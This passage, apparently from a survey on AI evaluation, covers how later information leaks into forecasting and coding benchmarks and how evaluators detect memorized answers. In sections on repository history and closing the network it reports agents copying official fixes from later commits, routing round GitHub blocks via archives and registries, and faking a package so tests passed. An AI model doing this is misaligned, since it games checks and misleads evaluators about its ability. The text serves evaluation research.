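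Forecasting sites present a similar problem. Some evaluators try to remove trivial questions by keeping only those that attracted many forecasters. Paleka and colleagues found that more than half of Manifold's questions in each month from July 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters, and that many of these were reasonable questions. This filter is especially likely to remove questions that resolve quickly. It can also introduce hindsight, because a question may attract forecasters only after events have made it interesting. If evaluators filter by popularity at all, they should use the number of forecasters on the as-of date.

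A prompt should reveal no more than a real user would know. Semgrep asked its models to find "the vulnerability" in a file, which reveals that there is one. Fort suspects that the wording of AISLE's prompt encouraged the models to report flaws. A neutral prompt would ask the system to review the code and report any security flaw it can support, or none. The evaluator would use the same wording for faulty and clean files. David and Gervais allowed their models to report no finding, but their list of bug patterns shows that even a prompt used for every task can contain hints.

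Evaluators could adapt the classifier check for forecasting questions to find such hints. They would give a model everything that accompanies the code, such as file names, lengths and tags, but not the code itself. If the model can pick out the faulty files much more often than chance, the task descriptions or the choice of clean files reveal something about which files are faulty.

### Known bugs in new places

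Evaluators can also move a known flaw to hide its location. For ZeroDayBench, Lau and colleagues took flaws with a CVE and rebuilt them in different open-source projects, so the public patch for the original flaw does not show where the new one is. The evaluators also know what they added and where, so they do not need to infer the label from a later repair.

If a system finds a bug that was moved into a different project, this suggests that it can recognize a familiar kind of mistake in a new place. This is stronger evidence of skill than finding the original bug, but the system may still have learned the pattern from the original patch. Moving the bug can also make the task artificially easy, because the inserted code may differ in style from the code around it, and a model that knows the host project well may notice the change. To check for this, the evaluator can make harmless changes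 of similar size to other files and see whether the system reports those too.

Researchers can also leave the flaw in its original project but change its form. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes altering the repaired code so that the repair no longer works, which brings the flaw back in a different form. The study used these altered flaws to test repair rather than discovery. In a discovery test, they would be less useful than flaws moved to another project, because a model that has memorized which function the developers repaired could still use that to locate the flaw.

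## Keeping later information out of search and code repositories

Even if a task is newer than the model and its wording doesn't hint at the answer, a system with tools may look it up on the web or in the project's later commits. Evaluators have more control over this than over training data, because they choose the tools. But most restrictions also remove something a real user's system would have.

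### Why date filters fail

Google and other search engines let users limit results to pages from before a certain date. Paleka and colleagues show several ways later information gets past this filter.

The search engine sometimes has the wrong date for a page. A search for "jan 6" limited to results from before 2020 returned, as its top result, a page with an incorrect date that contained later information.

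Publishers also edit pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and asked for results from January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Either someone had updated the page or its date was wrong.

A web page with an old article can also contain newer material, such as comments, advertisements and links to recent stories. A later study included a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing recent, but the list of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

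Ranking is harder to fix, because it can leak information even when every page is old. The second result for "jan 6" explained how the US Electoral College works, which became relevant to the date only in 2021, when a crowd attacked the Capitol as Congress counted the electoral votes. A search for "wuhan" with results from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the Covid-19 pandemic. Google ranks old pages with its current algorithm, so pages that later became important may rise to the top. Paleka and colleagues can only infer this from the results, but it is hard to think of another reason why a virology institute would be so prominent in a search for a city of millions.

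### How often search reveals the outcome

The missile question comes from *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which measured these leaks on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. The researchers ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

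| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with a page that strongly suggests or reveals the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with a page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The figures for questions may be somewhat too high. The model's ratings matched human ratings on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and with 100 pages per question, a single mistaken rating can make a question count as leaky. Many forecasting systems would also read far fewer than 100 pages. Recent as-of dates reduce the problem but do not remove it. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information for questions from 2021, and 27% did for questions from 2025.

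To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only leak-free pages, and 0.108 with only pages that strongly suggested or revealed the answer.

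El Lahib and colleagues chose these 93 questions because the search had found a page with the answer, and a normal system would read leaky and leak-free pages together, so the result does not show that published backtests are wrong by that much. But the leak-free pages hardly helped, so if adding search had improved the score on these questions, most of the improvement would have come from leakage.

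### Screening results or freezing the web

The easiest remedy is to add more checks to live search. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses four: a date filter, a language model that screens the results for leaks, date limits on the other tools, and a block on pages that settle the questions, such as the betting page itself. The date filter is still useful because without it the screening model would have to discard most of the results.

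Screening can also raise scores by removing misleading evidence, as Paleka and colleagues point out. Suppose an article from March predicted that a bill would fail, and the newspaper rewrote it in June after the bill passed. The screening model correctly removes the new version, but a forecaster in March would have read the original and perhaps believed it. The system doesn't encounter the original prediction, so it still looks better than it is.

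A frozen archive avoids this if someone saved the original article. The Reddit archive that Ye and colleagues use is a fixed snapshot, so anyone can repeat the test later and search the same posts. However, the model cannot read newspapers or official documents unless someone has posted their contents, and a snapshot can include posts that users edited after the as-of date. Archives of the wider web are more realistic, but someone has to collect the pages in time. El Lahib and colleagues describe one by the company FutureSearch, which saved pages before its questions resolved but ranks them with live Google search, so their order may still reflect later events.

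Paleka and colleagues suggest replacing the modern search engine with a simple keyword index. The usual method, TF-IDF, ranks pages higher when they often contain the query's words, and gives more weight to words that few other pages contain. It has no learned associations, so it would not connect "jan 6" with the Electoral College unless the old pages did. The evaluator should calculate the weights only from pages that existed on the as-of date. Keyword search is much worse than modern search, however. For example, a query about layoffs would miss an article that mentions only job cuts. An older embedding model, which matches texts by meaning, would find more such articles and is safe if its training ended before the as-of date.

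The most cautious option is to exclude the open web entirely. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) does this and also excludes all news feeds, because publishers keep editing pages and live widgets bypass date filters. This makes the score more trustworthy, but it only measures how well a model forecasts without news.

None of these studies compares the remedies on the same questions, so nobody knows how much each one reduces accuracy. For most forecasting tests, a frozen archive with a keyword index seems the best choice, because its main fault is understating the system's ability. Live search with screening is acceptable for development, but not for a published score.

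### Data as first published

Financial data can also leak later information when companies revise their past figures. Enron later made drastic changes to its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer contain the original figures. If a backtest set in June 2001 uses the revised earnings, Enron will look much weaker than it did to investors at the time, and a model may predict its collapse from figures that did not yet exist.

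A point-in-time database stores each figure with the date it became public, and adds a correction as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. A query for June 2001 then returns the earnings that Enron had reported by that month. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends the same rule for documents, so that the system receives only what was available at the time of the decision. It also recommends an embargo, a time gap that keeps out commentary written after the event.

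Evaluators of other systems can store economic statistics, opinion polls and CVE entries this way, since all of these get revised. This is easy for new data, but evaluators can't recover original figures that no one saved.

### What a copy of a project can still contain

In a bug-fixing test, the evaluator usually copies a project's repository and returns it to the commit just before the fix, which is known as a checkout. This changes the files in the working folder, but the rest of the copied history stays on the disk. Other traces of the fix can remain too:

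| What remains | How it can reveal the fix |
|---|---|
| Later commits and branches (parallel lines of development) | They contain the fix, and an agent can often find it by the bug's number |
| Tags (names for particular commits, often releases) | A tag for a later release leads to the repaired code |
| Changelogs in newer copies of the software | They describe what the developers repaired |
| Newer dependencies and installed programs | They may include the fix or work only with the repaired code |
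| Tests written for the fix | They show what the repaired code must do |

These traces can help the agent even if it never sees the fix in them. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq. The evaluators had installed a later version of jq on the test system, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix.

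The best-known case is SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task gives the model a problem report from one of 12 Python projects and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check the model's solution. (SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked selection of these tasks. Its contamination through training is a separate concern.) In 2025, a report on the benchmark's issue tracker showed that agents could read future commits, including the fix. The maintainers had tried to hide this history, but their code did not remove all of it. Based on only a quick search, they said that only recent models had exploited the mistake, in a small fraction of runs. They then removed the later history from the test environments, and Jain reports further clean-up in early 2026.

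*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found the same fault in the software for building the multilingual version of SWE-bench, which had removed later commits from the Python projects but not from those in other languages. It tested eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing those commits. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. Each model had only one run in each condition, so the smaller changes could be chance, but none of the eight scored higher afterwards, which is good evidence of a real effect.

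### Scores with the answers out of reach

Jain works at Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, and tested what happens when agents lose access to both the history and the open web. On the multilingual tasks, the scores were:

| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |
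| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |

Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 15 points with open access but by only 6 with restricted access. Restricting access also moved Opus 4.6 from last to second among these four. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. Composer is Cursor's own model, so the company had little reason to exaggerate its fall. Part of each fall may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. But Opus 4.6's score barely fell, which suggests that the tasks seldom require such help.

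Agents often copy answers to tasks they could solve without copying. By Jain's count, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 55 of every 100 tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks, and still solved 237 of them without access to GitHub. The share of copied answers is therefore a poor estimate of how much leakage raised the score.

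### Closing the repository and the network

The simplest way to remove later history is to make a new repository whose only commit is the faulty version. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) does this by default. In a trial that kept the history, its agent searched the log for the bug's number and opened the original fix before editing any code.

Reducing the repository to a single commit also removes the earlier history, which developers use to learn why a line exists or when a bug appeared. The evaluator can instead delete only the history after the as-of date, but this is easier to get wrong, as SWE-bench's maintainers discovered. A single commit is the better default unless the test is meant to measure how well an agent uses history. In either case, the evaluator should search the finished environment for distinctive lines of the fix and keep the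 hidden tests elsewhere until grading. The setup in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), moves the original history to a hidden folder during the run. A capable agent might find it there, so storing it on a separate machine would be safer.

Removing the history achieves little if the agent can download the project again. CAIS therefore blocks GitHub's addresses, but warns that stronger models may find other ways. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes such a case at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. One model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 20% over a weekend because it was reading later commits. After the team removed those commits and blocked GitHub, agents looked for solutions in web archives, on other code hosts and in package registries, where developers get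 software to install. Jain's restricted setup still allows package registries, so evaluators who copy it should block later releases of the tested project.

Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model itself. They also turn off search tools that run on the model company's servers, because blocking internet access on the test machine would not stop them. This is the safest arrangement, but it prevents agents from reading documentation or installing missing software. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) also bans web access, although agents then cannot open links and images in the problem reports. Some benchmarks include tasks that require the internet, such as downloading a video.

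Agents may also respond badly to the block. Some agents tested by Dan and colleagues made a fake software package when they could not download the real one, and their solutions passed the tests on the machine they had altered. The researchers caught this by applying each solution to a fresh copy of the project and testing it there. Evaluators can avoid some of these failures by installing in advance everything the task needs, in versions from the as-of date.

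Jain notes that open access is legitimate when a test is meant to measure how agents use the resources around a project, and prefers private projects for such tests because their fixes are not online. Cursor has its own benchmark of this kind. The drawback of using private projects is that outsiders cannot check the tasks.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records the agent's commands, searches and stated reasoning, so a reviewer can look for leaks that the restrictions did not block. Jain's reviewer, another AI agent, read 731 transcripts without knowing which attempts had passed. Withholding the results was sensible, because a reviewer who knows that an attempt succeeded may be quicker to suspect cheating.

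Automatic review is affordable on this scale, but Adams and colleagues warn that their model reviewers catch only the kinds of cheating described to them. So they also have people read transcripts, which is slow. Some cases require judgement. One agent found a published program for a problem related to its task and used it as inspiration, which many programmers would consider normal work.

Evaluators should tell the agent in advance what counts as cheating. When Poolside added an instruction not to use online solutions or copy from other branches, cheating decreased but did not stop. The instruction also meant the evaluators could fairly penalise agents that ignored it.

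*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* marks a successful attempt as failed if the transcript contains either of two commands for reading history. This rule takes little effort to apply and is consistent, but it penalises an agent that looked only at old commits. Failing every attempt that copied an answer can also badly underrate a model. In the case Dan and colleagues describe, it would have discarded 237 successes that held up without GitHub. It is fairer to repeat the suspect attempts with the leak closed and use the new results.

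For forecasts, a reviewer can check whether the system relied on facts from after the as-of date, as Zhang, Chen and Stadie did by dating the claims in each model's reasoning. This works for pages that were edited later or misdated, but not for search rankings influenced by later events, because the pages returned, such as old pages about a virology institute, may contain no later facts.

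## Testing whether a model remembers the answers

Even without the web or the project's history, a model can still repeat a fix that it learned in training. Dates tell an evaluator only whether the model could have learned it. To find out whether it did, evaluators use five kinds of test, which differ in what they require:

| Test | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Search the training data for the task or its answer | The training data |
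| Check how well the model predicts the text | The probability the model gives each word |
| Ask the model to recall the answer | Ordinary use of the model |
| Alter the task and see whether the score falls | Altered tasks that are no harder |
| Compare scores on public and private code | Private code with similar recorded bugs |

### Searching the training data

The usual search splits a text into overlapping runs of consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) and counts how many of them also occur in the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used runs of 13 tokens and accepted a text as unseen only if fewer than 20% of its runs matched. A patch of 40 tokens has 28 such runs, so six matches are enough to reject it.

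They could do this because the developers of OLMo 2, the model family they studied, published all its training data, which most companies don't do. The size of training data is another obstacle. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) puts The Stack v2, a widely used collection of code for training models, at more than 90 terabytes.

False alarms come from text that many documents share, such as licence notices and copied functions. Shi and colleagues left out scientific papers from one archive and a set of mathematical code because none of their candidate unseen examples from these sources passed the filter. The search also misses paraphrased answers, such as a blog post that explains a fix without quoting it. A one-line patch may have fewer than 13 tokens, too few to search for.

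*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats a match only as a lead, which a person must confirm in the original source. If evidence is missing, the audit records "unknown" instead of assuming the task is clean.

### Membership tests

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and it tends to predict text from its training data better than other text. A membership test uses this to score how likely it is that the model trained on a given text. The simplest version averages the log probabilities of all the tokens in the text. Another uses only the least probable tokens, because models predict routine code well whether or not they have seen it. A third compares the text with slightly altered copies, to distinguish remembered text from text that is easy to predict. All of these tests need the token probabilities, and Song (2026) notes in *Cross-Context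 Verification* that this rules out most models that are available only through an API.

Membership tests can seem to work when they only detect the age of a text. Several earlier studies took the texts a model had seen in training from before 2017 and the unseen ones from after 2023. A reader could tell many of these apart by topic and vocabulary without consulting the model. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality, until a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance at separating them. The best of 18 membership tests then had an average AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

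The Poisoned Chalice competition, which Katzy and colleagues organised in 2026, tried such tests on code. Participants received files in five programming languages. Some came from the training data of the StarCoder2 models, and the others were neither exact nor near copies of anything in it. The organisers kept only files that a word-counting classifier had put in the wrong group, so that participants could not identify the training files from keywords. For the final ranking, they used new files and added a second model, Mellum, that participants had not worked with.

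Two teams submitted methods. The winner, SERSEM, had an AUC of 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum. The other submission and the organisers' three standard tests scored between 0.56 and 0.62. SERSEM gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and other traces of an individual programmer. It also uses the model's internal activity, so it works only on models with downloadable weights.

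Even the winning method is not accurate enough to determine whether a model trained on a particular bug fix. Suppose a model trained on 100 of the 500 fixes in a benchmark. A test with an AUC of about 0.77 might correctly flag 60 of those and wrongly flag 80 of the other 400, so most of the flagged fixes would be ones the model had never seen. A stricter threshold would reduce the false positives but also miss most of the fixes the model had seen. Patches are probably harder to judge than the whole files in the competition, since the second team's method did worse when it used only the first 200 or 300 tokens of each file.

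### Recall prompts and the audit of SWE-bench Verified

In a recall test, the evaluator gives the model part of a task and asks for something the prompt does not contain, such as the fix for a bug. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

OpenAI first noticed signs of memorization in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, a web framework, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI attributes this to Django's release notes, so the model may not have been trained on the benchmark or the patch. This would still count as contamination, because the release notes revealed part of the answer.

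The company then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each of the 500 tasks. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, official fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its approach, rewrite the system prompt or supply the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task the reply contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could have given the answers away, so a further judge checked the strong cases for such leaks. People then reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published.

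The post's transcripts, one for each model, are not equally convincing. Gemini received only the task's ID, so it could not have worked out the answer from the prompt, yet it described the bug and produced both changed lines with their line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received the ID and part of the description. It wrote the correct two lines but put them before a step that can fill in a missing username, while Django's developers put them after it. The fix was therefore not quite exact, although OpenAI says it was. The output is still good evidence of memory, because the new lines also check for a missing password, which the prompt did not mention. However, a programmer might have added that check unprompted.

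The transcript for Claude Opus 4.5 is the weakest evidence. The model quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But those lines were in the public code until the fix deleted them. The model must have trained on some version of Astropy, but the quotation does not show that it had seen the fix.

Song tested the same three tasks on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with five separate attempts at each. Song expected a remembered fix to come out the same every time and reasoning to produce varied solutions. On each of the two Django tasks, the model gave five identical answers that closely matched the official fix, in under six seconds on average and without any analysis. On the Astropy task, it analysed the problem first, and its solutions varied. This agrees with the weaker reading of the Astropy transcript, but Song used a different model and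 only nine tasks in all. The method can also give a false alarm when a bug has one obvious short fix.

### What recall shows

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. The Gemini transcript supports this well and the GPT-5.2 transcript fairly well. But OpenAI picked the transcripts as strong cases and did not say how many of the 500 tasks produced such a transcript. It also gave no results for tasks the models could not have seen, which would have shown how often the procedure gives a false positive.

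Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, looked for leakage in the same 500 tasks. Human experts revealed each task description piece by piece and checked whether the model's replies contained correct details it had not yet been shown. Every model tested showed signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the patch or its tests in more than 18%.

The lower figure is safer because the higher one appears to include cases where a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows a project well can often guess from the bug. Song cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models correctly named up to 76% of file paths from the benchmark, but also up to 53% of paths from outside it. The gap between these figures is the evidence of memory, and the 76% alone would greatly exaggerate how much models remember.

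Recall shows that a model was exposed to an answer, but not how many points the exposure added to its score, because the model might have solved the task anyway. Estimating this gain requires a further comparison.

A model that fails to recall an answer may still have seen it in training. The model may decline to recite the text, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt. GPT-4o denied that Biden and Xi had met, but Paleka and colleagues reversed its answer with one line of prompting. A model may also remember too little to recite a fix but enough to choose the right file or parameter. GPT-5.2 mentioned `edit_only` while solving a task, but it might not have done so if asked directly about the patch.

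Some evaluators look for signs of memorization in the solutions themselves. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares agents' successful solutions with the official ones and finds little similarity. As the paper says, this does not prove that contamination is absent. An agent can express a remembered idea in new code. High similarity can also mislead, since two good programmers may write the same short fix. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a model-based auditor that estimates the probability that each patch was memorized and discounts overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.

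### Faulty tests are a separate problem

The same OpenAI post reports another audit, separate from the memory findings. It covered 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

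That is 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. The true total may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. But the 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a model had trouble with them, and it does not measure how many answers the models had memorised.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends checking separately for solutions in the training data and for bad tests because they need different remedies. Either problem can occur without the other, but they interact. If a test requires an unstated detail, a model that remembers the official fix can pass while a better programmer fails. Such tests lower the scores of uncontaminated models and widen the advantage of contaminated ones.

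### Altered tasks

If a model relies on memory, changing a task's familiar features without changing the bug should lower the model's score. Chen and colleagues made four such changes to the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the description, renamed the project's files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing how it behaved. For the last two changes, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

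| Model | Original tasks | All four changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Of the three models tested with only the description reworded, two scored the same as before and DeepSeek lost 2 points. Renaming lowered all three scores by 6 to 7.4 points. An evaluator who only paraphrased the tasks would have missed most of the drop.

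The changes might lower a model's score by making the tasks harder, rather than by keeping it from using remembered answers. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the changes, which suggests that the changes do not in themselves make tasks harder. But the check covered only one model and about 19 successes, and the newer tasks may come from less famous projects, which the model would have known less well even without the changes.

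Familiarity with a project is also partly legitimate knowledge. A developer who has used Django for ten years would work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it, even if they had never seen the fix. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 after the changes but arrived at the same patch. To isolate memory of the fixes, an evaluator could make the same changes to bugs from the same projects, but fixed after the model's release. If the score fell equally on those bugs, the cause would be familiarity with the project.

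Renaming files can also cause a false alarm if the original names contain hints. Korda and Evron (2026) point out in *OpenAnt* that file names in the Juliet Test Suite, a large collection of artificial security flaws, state the type of flaw. Renaming those files would lower the score of even a model that had never seen the suite.

### Public and private code

A company's unpublished code should not be in any model's training data, whatever the cutoff. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on both such code and open-source code. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and the software company CQSE, collected 100 publicly recorded flaws from open-source Java projects and 35 flaws from Teamscale, CQSE's commercial product. They gave each model the files that developers had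 changed to fix a flaw and asked which functions were vulnerable. A finding counted as correct if it included at least one function that the developers had changed.

All five models had lower precision, recall and F1 on the private code than on the public code. Average precision was 34% on the private code and 56% on the public code, and average F1 was about 20 points lower. The difference in precision was statistically significant for four of the models.

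Memorisation could explain this result, but so could a harder private test. All the private flaws come from one program, which may be unusually difficult, and Dozono and colleagues warn against generalising from it. The mix of flaws also differed, since injection flaws, in which a program treats hostile input as commands, made up 54 of the 100 public cases but only 10 of the 35 private ones. GPT-4o did slightly better on injection flaws in the private code than in the public code, while all five models did worse on access-control flaws. As with the renamed projects, the models may also know open-source libraries and coding habits better in general.

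The researchers then split the public flaws by date, with 81 CVEs from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 or later. F1 was lower on the newer group for every model, but the difference was significant only for o3-mini. They call the result inconclusive. The split could hardly have shown whether the models remembered the answers, because most of the newer flaws could also have been in the training data. All but one date from 2023, and the models' cutoffs range from October 2023 to October 2024.

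A stronger study would use private code from several companies and match the flaws by type and the files by length. The evaluator also needs the model's developer to promise not to train on the submitted code, or the test will not stay private.

### SWE-bench Pro since February 2026

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its probe had found some recall in SWE-bench Pro too, but the cases were much rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

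Since then, evaluators have learned mostly about faulty tasks. A day after the recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The audit found that many tests barely checked the required behaviour and many descriptions gave away details of the official solution. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The company's automated pipeline had flagged 200 tasks, and its human reviewers had flagged 249.

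In October, Dan and colleagues released a revised version. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642, and the best model solved 99.4% of those. In 141 of the original tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the description didn't state. The researchers added the missing information to 119 of these and dropped the rest. This makes the benchmark fairer, but passing one of these tasks no longer suggests that a model knew something it hadn't been told. The revision does not address memorization. The official fixes are still public, so the best model may have solved some tasks from memory.

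There is less direct evidence about whether models remember the answers. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote in which Anthropic says that its screens flagged some problems in its SWE-bench tests as possibly memorised, and that Claude Opus 4.7 still improves on Opus 4.6 on the remaining problems. But the published score of 64.3% includes the flagged problems, and Anthropic did not say which they were.

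SWE-bench Pro also has private tasks. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a full set of 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, divided into public, held-out and commercial parts. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, tests models under a standard set-up and ranks them. According to the software vendor Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both of Scale's rankings in September 2026, solving 61.5% of the public tasks and 51.5% of the commercial ones. Memory could explain the gap, but as with Teamscale, the private projects may just be harder.

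### Exposure inferred from dates in EVMBench

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMBench in February 2026. It tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Its 120 flaws come from 40 audits, mostly public contests in 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, compared the audit dates with the models' training cutoffs and concluded that the best-performing models had probably trained on the audit reports.

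That inference is reasonable, but OpenZeppelin reported no recall test, so it shows only that exposure was possible. EVMBench blocks web access during the test, but this does not stop a model from recalling its training data. EVMBench also includes a canary, a distinctive string that lets developers find its files and remove them from future training data. As OpenZeppelin points out, the canary does not remove the original audit reports, which were already public.

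OpenZeppelin then examined audits from after August 2025, which it thought models were least likely to have memorized. It concluded that four flaws the benchmark rates as severe are invalid, because the attacks described would fail. The company sells audits and is developing AI security tools, so it has an interest in the outcome, but others can check its reasoning against the code. Some models may have trained on even these recent audits. OpenZeppelin gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a cutoff of May 2025, but Anthropic's overview says the model's training data run to January 2026.

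The invalid flaws could also distort a test for memory. A model that correctly ignores them loses points on the recent audits because the answer key is faulty. An evaluator who compared its scores on old and recent audits might then wrongly conclude that it remembered the old ones.

### Running a recall test

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model can still run a useful recall test:

1. For each task, choose a detail of the fix that appears neither in the prompt nor in the earlier code, such as the name of a new parameter.
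2. Write several prompts in advance and use a fresh session for each.
3. Ask the same kind of question about bugs from the same projects that became public after the model's release, to measure how often it guesses correctly.
4. Have someone judge the replies without knowing which group each task belongs to.
5. Report the share of tasks with correct details in both groups, and record the others as "no recall found".

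If a model gives the right detail for 60 of 200 older bugs and 5 of 50 newer ones, the newer bugs put its rate of lucky guesses at about 10%. Guessing would then account for roughly 20 of the 60 correct replies on older bugs, and memory is the likelier explanation for the other 40. The evaluator cannot tell which 40 without examining the replies. The model may also have seen fixes for some of the 140 older bugs without a correct reply.

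## Estimating how much leakage raised the score

Recall tests cannot show how many points the remembered answers added to a score. To estimate that, evaluators usually compare the model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff and attribute the difference to leakage.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

The comparison requires dated tasks. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected programming problems from online contests, mostly on LeetCode and AtCoder, tagged each with its contest date, and plotted each model's success rate by month. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month the model was released. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems dated after its cutoff.

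On AtCoder problems, scores stayed fairly level over the same months. If the models had merely been less familiar with recent material, those scores should have fallen too. Jain and colleagues conclude that the models had probably trained on the older LeetCode problems. Their conclusion is convincing for DeepSeek even without a formal control, because the methods for solving contest problems hardly change in four months.

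Researchers still use the same check. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), a study of functional programming languages, GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java tasks from before its cutoff and 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, its success rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, it stayed low throughout. The paper suggests contamination as a possible explanation for this pattern. If the later tasks were harder, scores would probably have fallen in all four languages, but the OCaml and Haskell scores were already low and had little room to fall.

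Dated tasks also become outdated as models are trained on more recent data. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes a LiveCodeBench release with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025 and follows the common practice of testing only on a recent part of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026, so no part of that release is recent enough to rule out leakage.

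The check is less reliable for forecasts, because knowing about recent events helps. Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models did better on earlier questions than on later ones, even though every question resolved after the model's cutoff. The gaps were between 0.044 and 0.061, measured as each model's Brier score improvement over the crowd's forecast at the time.

The size of the gap depended on how long a period the questions covered. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the same questions from March to July 2026, no gap was distinguishable from zero, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. They attribute the original gaps to recency, but their comparison does not rule out that the crowd was also easier to beat on the older questions. Memorised outcomes did not cause the gaps, unless the developers' stated cutoffs are badly wrong.

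### Why scores alone are not enough

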